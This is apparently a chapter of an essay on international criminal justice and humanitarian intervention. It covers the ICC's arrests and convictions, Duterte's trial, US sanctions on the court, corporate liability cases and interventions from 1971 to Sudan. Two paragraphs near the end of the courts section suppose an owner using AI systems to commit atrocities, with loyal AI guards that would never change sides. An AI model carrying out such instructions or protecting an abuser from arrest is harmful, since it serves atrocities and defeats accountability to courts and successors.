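The Rome Statute gives no immunity to officials of any rank, but the ICC's record depends on which suspects governments hand over. The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* reports more than 60 arrest warrants and 9 summonses since 2002, with 32 suspects at large in early 2026. States have delivered only a little over twenty people into the court's detention.

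By the end of 2025 the ICC had convicted nine people of atrocities: three Congolese militia leaders, two members of an Islamist group in Mali, a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, a Sudanese militia leader, and two militia leaders from the Central African Republic. (The Minnesota count is seven and seems to leave out the last two. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of lawmakers, records their guilty verdicts in July 2025.) The court had also convicted five people of interfering with witnesses. It has acquitted four people, including Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Ivory Coast, and Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo. This is a meagre result for a court that now costs nearly €200 million a year.

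All nine were African, and African governments have complained of bias. However, Uganda, Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic had themselves asked the prosecutor to investigate, and the Security Council had referred Darfur. The pattern has more to do with who cooperates, since governments that want help against rebels readily hand them over but are much less willing to hand over their own officials.

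Cases against people in power can fail, as they did in Kenya. The ICC charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over the violence after the 2007 election, and voters then elected them president and deputy president. Witnesses withdrew, prosecutors complained of bribery and missing records, and the cases collapsed in 2014 and 2016. According to AFP's *The International Criminal Court*, Sudan's army arrested its former president Omar al-Bashir in 2019 but had still not handed him over by early 2025.

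The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did much better, eventually accounting for all 161 people it indicted. But NATO troops in Bosnia made some of the arrests, and Serbia and Croatia had a reason to cooperate because they wanted to join the European Union.

### The trial of Rodrigo Duterte

Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, is the most prominent person now on trial at the ICC. Prosecutors accuse him of organising murders in his "war on drugs", first as mayor of Davao City and then as president. Estimates of the number killed range from 6,000, according to police, to 30,000, according to human rights groups (Cole, 2026, *'The Punisher' Duterte on trial*).

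Duterte took the Philippines out of the court in March 2019, but a state that leaves remains answerable for crimes committed while it was a member. The charges therefore stop in 2019. According to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026), judges issued a secret warrant on 7 March 2025, Duterte was in the court's custody five days later, and judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity in April 2026. His lawyers said he was too frail for trial, but a panel of medical experts unanimously disagreed. AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports that the trial opened on 30 November 2026 and that Duterte, who is 81, pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that the killings do not amount to crimes against humanity.

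Philippine police arrested Duterte after his family fell out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who had previously refused to cooperate with the International Criminal Court. A change of government also allowed Hissène Habré to be tried in Senegal. In both cases, the law had been in place for years before local politics made an arrest possible.

### Putin, Netanyahu and the duty to arrest

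In March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the removal of Ukrainian children to Russia. In November 2024 it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member, but the ICC claims jurisdiction because the alleged crimes took place in Ukraine and Palestine, which have accepted it. *Resilient Justice*, by the Geneva International Centre for Justice, notes that the judges rejected Israel's challenges and its request to withdraw the warrants.

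Members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) must arrest people named in its warrants, but several have not. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023 because the government there might have had to arrest him. A year later he made a state visit to Mongolia, also a member, which received him with a guard of honour. He visited Tajikistan, another member, in October 2025. Netanyahu visited Hungary in April 2025, and Viktor Orbán's government did not arrest him. ICC judges ruled that Mongolia and Hungary had broken their obligations, but could only report the two countries to the other members.

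Governments have a legal argument for not arresting foreign leaders, as well as a political motive. The Rome Statute removes the immunity of its members' leaders, but Russia and Israel never agreed to it, and it says the court should not ask a member to breach its duties to a third state. In 2019 the ICC's appeal judges held that heads of state have no immunity before an international court, so Jordan should have arrested Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited. Many lawyers doubt this reasoning, because Jordanian police would have made the arrest and Jordan owed him immunity under customary international law. France made a similar argument for Netanyahu's immunity in 2024. If this argument is right, any state can protect its leaders by staying out of the treaty.

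Members sometimes ignore the court even when no head of state is involved. In January 2025, Italy arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan whom the court wanted over abuses in a prison. Italy returned him to Libya two days later without consulting the court, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Developments H1 2025*. Germany, by contrast, arrested another Libyan suspect, Khaled El Hishri, that year and surrendered him to the court.

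### Withdrawals and sanctions

A state may leave the ICC by giving a year's notice. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Orbán announced Hungary's withdrawal during Netanyahu's visit, but he lost power before it took effect. ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remain a Member of the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that parliament voted on 27 May 2026 to stay, six days before membership would have lapsed. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, also said in September 2025 that they were leaving. The court still had 125 members in December 2026, as many as in early 2025.

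Pressure from non-members is now a bigger threat to the ICC. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or certain allies. In September the US Treasury sanctioned the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designation Updates*, 2025). By December nine of the ICC's elected officials, including six judges, were under sanctions, and the court's president told member states that the measures disrupted the officials' finances even in Europe. The Treasury sanctioned the president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026.

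On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Lee (2026) reports in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said "either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ...". American companies may not do business with the court, though a licence lets them maintain or wind down existing dealings for 180 days. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) notes separate exemptions for information technology, staff pensions and matters concerning detainees. Three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

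The United States objects that a treaty cannot give a court power over citizens of a country that never joined it. The usual answer is that France may try an American who commits murder in Paris, so it may also let an international court do so. This seems right for ordinary defendants, but less clearly so for soldiers and officials carrying out their government's policy, because the court would also be judging the policy of a state that has not consented. Still, accepting the American view would leave a small country unable to call on the ICC when a powerful non-member's army commits atrocities on its territory.

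The ICC's member states have responded cautiously. Their governing bureau called for the sanctions to end. Jimenez Martinez (2026) points out in *Regret Is Not a Defence* that Washington presents the months before the licence expires on 7 April 2027 as time for members to address its concerns. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* that on 7 December the members unanimously set terms for talks with the United States, hoping to soften or delay the sanctions.

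Russia has retaliated too. The Coalition for the ICC's *International Justice Day 2026* (2026) records that a Moscow court convicted nine ICC judges and prosecutors in their absence. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping jointly said that the ICC should not abuse its jurisdiction. Cole notes that Duterte's trial began less than two weeks later.

### Companies

When states negotiated the Rome Statute, France proposed giving the ICC jurisdiction over companies. Many countries had no criminal liability for companies in their own law, and the proposal failed. The court can try executives but has never tried one over business dealings. A 2014 African Union treaty would create a regional court with jurisdiction over companies, but hardly any state has ratified it.

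National courts have gone further. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of a chemical for making mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. The cement company Lafarge paid Islamic State to keep a Syrian factory running. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to support the group, a terrorism offence under American law, and agreed to pay $778 million. It was not charged in that case with complicity in the group's atrocities.

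Victims can also sue for damages. In *Nevsun v. Araya*, three Eritreans said the military had forced them to work at a gold and copper mine majority-owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the case, but in February 2020 Canada's Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that customary international law is automatically part of Canadian law, and that it was not "plain and obvious" that its prohibitions exclude companies. Two of the dissenters thought this went beyond anything states had accepted. Nevsun settled later that year for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether it was liable.

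American courts have moved in the opposite direction. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". It was almost never used until 1980, when a court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue the policeman who had tortured their son to death. Lawyers then turned to companies, which could pay larger damages. The Supreme Court gradually closed off these claims. In 2013 it excluded wrongs committed abroad, in 2018 it excluded foreign companies, and in 2021 it held that general corporate decisions made in America did not connect a claim closely enough to the country.

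In *Cisco v. Doe*, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China suppresses, said that Cisco, an American technology company, had developed a surveillance system that let the police identify and catch them, and that the police then tortured them. They accused Cisco of aiding torture, forced labour and crimes against humanity, and one also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

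On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. It held by six votes to three that courts may not create new rights to sue for breaches of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that creating such rights is Congress's job, and that these suits always risk harming foreign relations. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 covers people who subject someone to torture, but not people who help them do it. It did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

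Barrett's concern about foreign relations has some basis, since a verdict against Cisco would have required the court to find that Chinese officials broke international law. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* points out that Congress and the State Department had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* explains that only three claims survive: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, the wrongs that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised.

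The ruling may also undo one of the few victories against a company. In 2024 a jury ordered the military contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis who had suffered abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, where the company had supplied interrogators. In July 2026 CACI (2026) asked an appeals court to vacate the judgment because of *Cisco*.

Plaintiffs can still sue in other ways. In June 2024 a Florida jury ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38.3 million to relatives of men killed by Colombian paramilitaries it had financed. The claims rested on Colombian law, so *Cisco* does not affect that kind of case. But a claim under the law of the country where the abuse took place is likely to fail if that country's government wrote the law to permit the abuse.

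### Which defendants end up in court

Courts have mostly punished rebels, militia leaders and rulers who had lost power. No state has handed over a serving head of state to an international court. The ICC generally cannot try citizens of a non-member state for atrocities committed at home unless that state consents or the Security Council refers the situation. Business people sometimes face trial at home for knowingly helping a crime, but companies mostly face lawsuits, which they can settle.

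An owner who used AI systems to commit atrocities would have fewer people to blame. A general can say that his soldiers acted without orders, but an owner whose systems carried out instructions cannot, and the instructions might survive as a record. However, prosecutors today often depend on insiders to testify about what a leader said in private. If the owner employed nobody and controlled the records, prosecutors would have no insiders to question and the written evidence would be in the owner's hands.

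Arrest would be even harder. The police who arrested Duterte had once been under his command, but they obeyed his successor. An owner with loyal AI guards might never have a successor, and the guards would not change sides.

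## Case histories of intervention and of inaction

Courts usually reach a ruler only after he has lost power, when most of his victims are already dead. To stop a massacre in progress, outsiders have to use force or put enough pressure on the people responsible. They have done so occasionally, and historians still argue about nearly every case.

| Case | Abuse | Who acted, with what authority | Stated reason | What followed |
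|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Army massacres; estimates run from 26,000 dead (Pakistan) to 3 million (Bangladesh) | India, without the Security Council | Self-defence and a flood of refugees | Pakistan's surrender; independent Bangladesh |
| Cambodia, 1978–79 | About 1.7 million deaths under the Khmer Rouge | Vietnam, without the Council | Self-defence in a border war | End of the mass killing; occupation until 1989 |
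| Uganda, 1979 | Perhaps 300,000 deaths under Idi Amin | Tanzania and Ugandan exiles, without the Council | Self-defence after an invasion | Amin's exile; a new civil war |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Genocide of about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi | France, in late June, with the Council's authority | Protecting civilians | Rebel victory, which ended the genocide in July |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Killings and expulsions by Serbian forces | NATO, without the Council | Averting a humanitarian catastrophe | Serbian withdrawal; return of the refugees |
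| Libya, 2011 | Lethal force against protesters, then war with rebels | NATO and partners, under Resolution 1973 | Protecting civilians | Fall of Qaddafi; renewed civil war from 2014 |

### Three wars fought as self-defence

In 1971, Pakistan consisted of two territories with India between them. After an East Pakistani party won the national election, the army began killing the party's supporters, as well as students and Hindus, in the east on 25 March. About ten million people fled to India, which armed and trained Bengali guerrillas. When Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India launched a full invasion and won in thirteen days.

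India's ambassador told the Security Council that his country had the purest of motives, to rescue the people of East Bengal. But India relied mainly on self-defence, and on the argument that Pakistan had committed a form of aggression by driving ten million refugees into India. The Soviet Union, India's ally, vetoed three drafts calling for a ceasefire. The General Assembly then voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal. After eight months of slaughter, most governments still put Pakistan's territorial integrity first. India also gained a great deal from splitting its main rival in two. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), defended the invasion anyway, because India's mixed motives led it to do what the Bengalis wanted. Indian troops left within about three months.

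In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge killed, starved or worked to death about a fifth of the population in under four years. They also raided Vietnam, murdering more than 3,000 villagers at Ba Chuc in April 1978. Vietnam invaded that December and took Phnom Penh two weeks later. Vietnam told the Security Council there were two separate wars, its own border war in self-defence and a revolution by Cambodians against their rulers. Few governments believed the second part. France's delegate warned that it would be extremely dangerous to let states overthrow a regime because it was detestable. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, Western countries cut off aid, and the UN went on seating the Khmer Rouge's diplomats as Cambodia's representatives.

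Tanzania made much the same argument as Vietnam but got a very different response. Uganda, under Idi Amin, had seized a strip of Tanzanian territory in October 1978. President Julius Nyerere's army drove the Ugandan troops out, then advanced with a force of Ugandan exiles and captured Kampala in April 1979. The Security Council never met to discuss the invasion, and many governments quickly recognised Uganda's new rulers. The Cold War explains the contrast with Cambodia much better than the number of lives at stake. Vietnam was a Soviet ally with powerful enemies, while Amin had few allies left apart from Libya.

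All three governments had a plausible claim of self-defence at first, but toppling a government or dividing a state goes well beyond repelling an attack. None of them claimed a general right to rescue foreigners. All three were neighbours that had suffered raids or taken in refugees, so their wars are weak evidence of whether a distant state would act for strangers. Victory did not always end the killing. In Uganda, Milton Obote regained the presidency after a disputed election in 1980, and his army killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands, in the civil war that followed.

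### Rwanda

The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994. Their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had cabled UN headquarters in January about an informant who described hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent. Two weeks later the Security Council voted unanimously to cut the force to 270.

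No permanent member used its veto, because no government proposed a serious rescue plan in those weeks. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Somalia six months earlier, and US officials avoided the word "genocide" for fear that it would oblige them to act. Rwanda's government held one of the Council's elected seats throughout the killing. In May the Council authorised 5,500 troops, but governments took so long to provide men and vehicles that the force arrived after the genocide was over. France's operation in late June saved thousands of Tutsi but gave many of the killers a safe route into Zaire.

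Dallaire has maintained that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have prevented most of the deaths. The American political scientist Alan Kuperman disagreed in a 2000 analysis, calculating that most of the Tutsi victims died within about three weeks, before a large force could have flown in, and that a full American intervention would have saved about 125,000 people. Even this sceptical estimate is a very large number of lives. Dallaire's few hundred remaining troops, with almost no supplies, helped to protect more than 20,000 people, which suggests that reinforcing soldiers already in the country would have done much more good than sending new ones late.

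### Kosovo and "illegal but legitimate"

In 1998, Serbian forces fighting Albanian rebels in Kosovo, then a Serbian province, drove some 300,000 people from their homes. The UN Security Council demanded a halt, but Russia would not accept the use of force. Peace talks failed, and NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999. According to a 2021 NDU Press article, NATO aimed to stop an ethnic-cleansing campaign mainly through airpower, and its record with that method is a "trend of failure".

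During NATO's bombing, Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians from Kosovo and killed roughly 10,000. NATO had no troops on the ground to stop them, and its bombs killed about 500 civilians. Critics concluded that the bombing had caused the disaster it was meant to avert. In 2009 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that Serbian forces had run an organised campaign of expulsion, and that NATO's bombs were not the main reason people fled. But that finding doesn't show that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, would have gone as far if NATO had stayed out.

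Milošević gave in after 78 days, and nearly all the refugees returned within weeks. Then about 200,000 Serbs and Roma left, many fleeing revenge attacks that NATO's peacekeepers did not prevent.

In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden set up and the South African judge Richard Goldstone co-chaired, called NATO's 1999 bombing campaign "illegal but legitimate." The commission judged it illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. Its members wanted to close this gap between law and legitimacy, and they proposed criteria for future cases.

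### Libya: two resolutions and a change of aim

In February 2011, protests against Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, became an armed uprising within days. On 26 February the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the ruling family's assets and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Qaddafi's forces continued their offensive and retook most of the towns they had lost. By mid-March they were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city.

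The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none. France's foreign minister said there might be only hours left. The resolution imposed a no-fly zone and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but excluded any foreign occupation force. This was the first time the Council had authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government.

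Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, for reasons recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011). Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures or what their limits would be. India said the Council was acting on very little clear information. Brazil feared that force would end up "causing more harm than good" to the civilians it was meant to protect. China had similar doubts but deferred to the Arab League, which had asked for a no-fly zone, and to the African Union. Without those regional requests, there might well have been a veto.

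Bombing began two days later. The resolution did not authorise anyone to remove Qaddafi, but President Barack Obama had said on 3 March that he must go. In April Obama and the leaders of Britain and France wrote that NATO had to continue its operations as long as Qaddafi held power. Qatar sent the rebels weapons and hundreds of troops. The rebels took Tripoli in August and captured and killed Qaddafi in October.

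In *Who Lost Libya*, Chollet and Fishman (2015), both former Obama administration officials, blame Qaddafi for the change of aim. They say he refused every diplomatic offer, and that when American officials, including Chollet, met his envoys in Tunis that July, the envoys only blustered about foreign agents and al-Qaeda. In a published reply, Kuperman points out that Qaddafi had accepted an African Union ceasefire plan on 10 April, and that his government also offered on 26 May to negotiate a constitution. The rebels rejected both, with American support. Kuperman also cites a retired American admiral who said Washington cut off talks with Qaddafi's commanders three days into the bombing.

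Kuperman is more convincing on this point, because the demand that Qaddafi leave came before the bombing and the interveners never dropped it. Qaddafi's offers may still have been unreliable, since his government announced a ceasefire on 18 March and attacked Benghazi the next morning. The two aims were also difficult to separate in practice, because it is hard to protect a city indefinitely from an army whose commander still runs the country. But the states that abstained had let through a resolution on protecting civilians, and they had reason to feel cheated when NATO kept bombing after Benghazi was safe.

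### Did the bombing save lives in Libya?

Kuperman's *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (2013) concluded that NATO's intervention in Libya was "a model of failure". The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* summarizes his figures for policymakers. When NATO intervened, about 1,000 people had died and the rebels were retreating fast. Kuperman thought the war would otherwise have ended within about six weeks of its start. With NATO's help, the rebels fought on for another seven months, and at least 7,000 more people died. By his estimate, the intervention made the war about six times as long and multiplied its death toll at least sevenfold.

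The estimate depends on what Qaddafi's troops would have done in Benghazi. Kuperman says there was virtually no risk of a massacre, because the troops had not committed one in the towns they had already retaken. He also cites figures from Misrata, where the early fighting was heaviest. Of 949 people wounded there in the first seven weeks, only 30 were women or children, and 257 people died in a city of 400,000. These figures suggest that the army was mostly hitting fighters, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the wounded men may also have been civilians and NATO was bombing Qaddafi's forces for about three of the seven weeks. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that Qaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, which is hard to reconcile with Kuperman's claim that the government never intentionally targeted civilians.

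Chollet and Fishman stress what officials could see at the time. Qaddafi had promised "no mercy" and a house-to-house search for traitors, and families were fleeing the town of Ajdabiya as his troops shelled it. They concede that the decision was close and that Obama called it "51–49". Kuperman answers that neither Amnesty International nor Human Rights Watch had warned of an impending massacre. The National Interest's *Don't Blame NATO for Libya* objects that his conclusion requires "the most optimistic counterfactual outcome", because Benghazi was the centre of a far more serious revolt than any Qaddafi had faced.

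If Kuperman's totals for 2011 are right, the fall of Benghazi and its aftermath would have had to kill more than 7,000 people, about 1 per cent of the city's population, for the intervention to have saved lives that year. That is far above the rate in Misrata, but it is not far-fetched. The Syrian government killed at least 10,000 people, by most estimates, when it crushed a revolt in the smaller city of Hama in 1982. The intervention could also have been expected to save lives even if a massacre was unlikely, since a one-in-five chance of 35,000 deaths also comes to 7,000 expected deaths. Kuperman shows that a slaughter on that scale was improbable, but he doesn't show that the risk was close to zero.

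The count also gives every death equal weight. Shadi Hamid, in *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They’re wrong*, accepts a toll of about 8,000 for the war but notes that most of the dead were apparently combatants, and that Human Rights Watch found at least 72 civilians killed by NATO's air campaign. Someone who aims to protect civilians might accept trading fighters' lives for civilians' lives. But many of Qaddafi's fighters were conscripts who had little choice about being there.

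Hamid's main argument is that Libya would otherwise have become another Syria, because the rebels could expect prison or death if they surrendered and so would have kept fighting. He compares about 4,500 deaths in 22 months of Libya's second civil war with more than 400,000 in Syria. Libya has less than a third of Syria's population, which explains only part of the difference. Benjamin Friedman, replying in the Cato Institute's *No, Libya Intervention Wasn't Humanitarian Success*, questions whether Libya was heading for a war like Syria's. Qaddafi had beaten the rebels in most of the country in ten days, which the Syrian government never managed. Syria is also a strange example of what happens without intervention, since Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf states and the United States all armed or fought for someone there.

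The harm Libya suffered after 2011 adds to the case against the intervention, if NATO was responsible for it. Kuperman (2019), in *Did the R2P Foster Violence in Libya?*, counts more than 10,000 dead, around 400,000 people driven from their homes and a fall of almost two-thirds in output per person. The victorious rebels expelled 30,000 mostly black residents of Tawergha. Fighters and weapons from Libya helped Islamists seize northern Mali. Hamid replies that the second civil war began two and a half years after NATO left, and blames the failure to help Libyans rebuild. But the interveners had good reason to expect trouble in a country where Qaddafi had left no institutions independent of himself, and they had no plan for securing it. Chollet and Fishman say Libyans did not want foreign peacekeepers. This may be true, but it was foreseeable and should have counted against removing the government.

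Hamid also argues that later chaos cannot make a justified decision wrong. That is a fair standard for judging the leaders of 2011, who had to decide within days, but it is less useful for designing a rule about when to intervene, because the rule will be applied many times and its usual consequences matter.

### The British inquiry and Brazil's proposal

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee examined Britain's part in the war in Libya. At the first hearing, recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2015), the historian George Joffé said that fears of a massacre had been overstated. The committee largely agreed in its report, which UK Parliament's *Libya* (2015) lists under 14 September 2016. It found that the government had not seen that the threat to civilians was overstated or that the rebels included many Islamists. In its view, a limited mission to protect civilians had drifted into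 "an opportunist policy of regime change" by the summer of 2011. It held David Cameron, then prime minister, ultimately responsible for failing to develop a coherent strategy.

The government had told the committee, in a memorandum published by UK Parliament, that Qaddafi was preparing to assault Benghazi and had ignored Resolution 1970. In its response that November, it maintained that he "had the means and motivation to carry out his threats" and denied seeking regime change, according to the Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*. Wired-GOV's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) reports that the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that the initial wish to protect civilians was genuine but did not accept that ministers had understood what would follow. The National's commentary on the inquiry, *The imperfect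 nature of the UK's Libya report*, argues that the committee underestimated the danger Qaddafi posed.

The inquiry is valuable because a parliament was examining its own country's war, and most of the members came from the governing party. But it had the same evidence as everyone else on the central question. It could establish that ministers had seriously failed by not testing their assumptions, but not that the assumptions were false.

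Brazil drew a more general lesson, that the Security Council should supervise any force it authorises. It called its proposal "responsibility while protecting", a phrase that President Dilma Rousseff had used at the General Assembly in September 2011. The Igarapé Institute's *Implementing the Responsibility* (2013) describes the proposal as a response to the perception that Resolution 1973 was disproportionate and to allegations that NATO had used excessive force. The resolution did not require NATO to seek fresh approval when its aims grew, and once the bombing had started, any of the three Western permanent members could veto an attempt to end it.

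The Americans and Europeans objected that exhausting peaceful means first takes time, and that only nineteen days had passed between the two resolutions on Libya. Brazil (2016) restated the idea in a later debate, saying that states could often meet their responsibility through non-coercive measures, or through sanctions rather than military action, and that the choice of tools "can and frequently should" follow a sequence. That wording leaves room for emergencies. The demand for supervision during an operation was the better part of the proposal, because it would have addressed what went wrong in Libya without delaying a rescue.

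### Syria

Russia and China cast their first joint veto on Syria in October 2011, less than three weeks before Qaddafi's death. The draft resolution threatened only to consider further measures against the Syrian government. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia also had an ally, an arms customer and a naval base to protect, so it might have used its veto anyway. But the intervention in Libya gave it an argument that many other governments found persuasive.

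Later vetoes blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court in 2014 and reduced the number of border crossings open to UN aid. The UN human rights office estimated that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the Syrian war. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to strike, which led to a US-Russian plan under which Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. The Security Council backed the plan unanimously, but Syria kept or rebuilt some of its chemical weapons capability, as the attacks of 2017 and 2018 showed.

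Force might not have prevented most of the deaths in Syria's civil war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum commissioned a study of five points at which American policy could have been different, and the study found no alternative that was both realistic and clearly more effective at reducing atrocities. Supporters of intervention were outraged, and the museum withdrew the study. Good Authority's *How political science can shed light on the Holocaust Museum's Syria report* describes the study as a serious examination whose critics mostly neglected its substance. Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, after thirteen years of war.

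### Myanmar, Gaza and Sudan

UN investigators have described all three crises in the gravest terms, but the Security Council has done little in any of them to coerce those responsible.

A UN fact-finding mission said in 2018 that Myanmar's top generals should face investigation for genocide against the Rohingya. It asked the Security Council to refer the country to the International Criminal Court and impose an arms embargo. The Council did neither. China and Russia, which both sell Myanmar weapons, would probably have vetoed either measure. The resolution they allowed in December 2022 demanded an end to violence and the release of political prisoners, but provided no penalty for ignoring it.

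The United States protected Israel in the UN Security Council during the war in Gaza. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and by late 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed in the war that followed. Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six draft resolutions demanding a ceasefire or humanitarian pauses. It objected, among other things, that they did not condemn Hamas or make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. On 16 September 2025, two days before the sixth veto, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide, a finding Israel rejected as false.

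The United States brokered a ceasefire that took effect that October. In November the Council endorsed the American plan and authorised an international stabilisation force to work with Israel and Egypt, with Russia and China abstaining. The United States had blocked coercion of Israel, but it was also able to arrange a truce because Israel depends on its support. Civilians remained in danger after the ceasefire. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect reported in *Atrocity Alert No. 493* (September 2026) that Israeli officials were pushing for "migration" from Gaza, and warned that this put evidence of atrocities at risk.

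Sudan had no single protector on the Council, which makes it closer to Rwanda. War broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. In September 2024, a UN fact-finding mission called for an independent force to protect civilians and for extending the Darfur arms embargo to the whole country. The Secretary-General replied that the conditions for such a force did not exist. In November, Russia vetoed a draft resolution by Britain and Sierra Leone on protecting civilians, but that draft would not have sent troops either.

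In June 2024 the Council demanded that the RSF end its siege of El Fasher, a city in Darfur. The RSF ignored the demand and captured the city in October 2025. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, and in February 2026 the fact-finding mission said that the RSF's conduct there bore the hallmarks of genocide. UN officials had warned of such atrocities for more than a year. The United Arab Emirates denies widespread reports that it armed the RSF, and Western governments have been reluctant to confront a rich partner over them.

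### Kenya, where nobody sent troops

Violence broke out in Kenya after a disputed presidential election in December 2007. More than 1,100 people died and some 600,000 fled their homes. In January the African Union sent a panel led by Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General. He insisted on being the only mediator, so that neither side could seek better terms from another, and foreign governments backed him by threatening visa bans and aid cuts. On 28 February 2008 President Mwai Kibaki and his rival Raila Odinga agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister. Large-scale violence stopped soon afterwards.

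Supporters of R2P often call this its first success, and Annan later said that he had seen the crisis as an R2P case. The mediation probably saved many lives, at trivial cost compared with a war. But Kenya was an unusually promising case. Both leaders could gain something from a deal, businesses were losing money and wanted calm, and the elite depended on travel and trade with the countries making the threats. Myanmar's generals had much less to lose from a visa ban. The agreement also did not bring justice, since the later cases against Kenyan leaders at the International Criminal Court collapsed.

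### Selectivity, and why simple comparisons mislead

Outside governments have used force where the target was weak and where they had something to gain or little to lose. India wanted a smaller Pakistan, Vietnam and Tanzania wanted safer borders, and NATO members worried about refugees and the alliance's credibility in the Balkans. In Libya, Qaddafi had alienated nearly every Arab government. No one has proposed bombing a nuclear power to stop an atrocity. A powerful patron can protect a weaker state, as Russia protected Syria and the United States protected Israel. Sudan and Rwanda had no such protection, but no capable outsider cared enough to take the risk.

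This selectivity makes it much harder to judge the effect of intervention from past cases. Suppose there are ten crises in weak states, which would each cause 5,000 deaths without intervention, and ten in strong states, which would each cause 50,000. If outsiders intervene only in the weak states and their intervention doesn't change the death toll, the crises with intervention will still average 5,000 deaths and those without it 50,000. In a simple comparison, intervention will appear to prevent nine deaths out of ten.

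The bias can also make intervention look useless or harmful. If governments wait until a massacre is already terrible, as they did in Bosnia, the crises with intervention will include the worst ones. Comparing the same country before and after intervention can also mislead. Outsiders tend to act when the killing is near its peak, and it usually falls from there whether or not anyone acts, because the victims have fled or died or one side has won. In Kosovo, deaths instead rose sharply once the bombing began, but we can't tell from this how many people would have died in April 1999 without it.

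The list also omits cases in which a threat worked early. If a government considers a massacre and drops the idea for fear of intervention, historians may never hear of it. They may also never learn that rebels started a hopeless war because they expected a rescue, unless the rebels later admit it. We therefore cannot infer how often intervention works from a handful of famous cases, though we can study them to learn in detail how particular rescues succeeded or failed.

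## Case histories of humanitarian claims used as pretexts

A pretext is a humanitarian justification given for an action taken for other reasons. The people supposedly being rescued may not be in danger, or the action may not help them. Other motives don't always prevent a rescue, however. India wanted a smaller Pakistan in 1971, but its invasion also ended a massacre.

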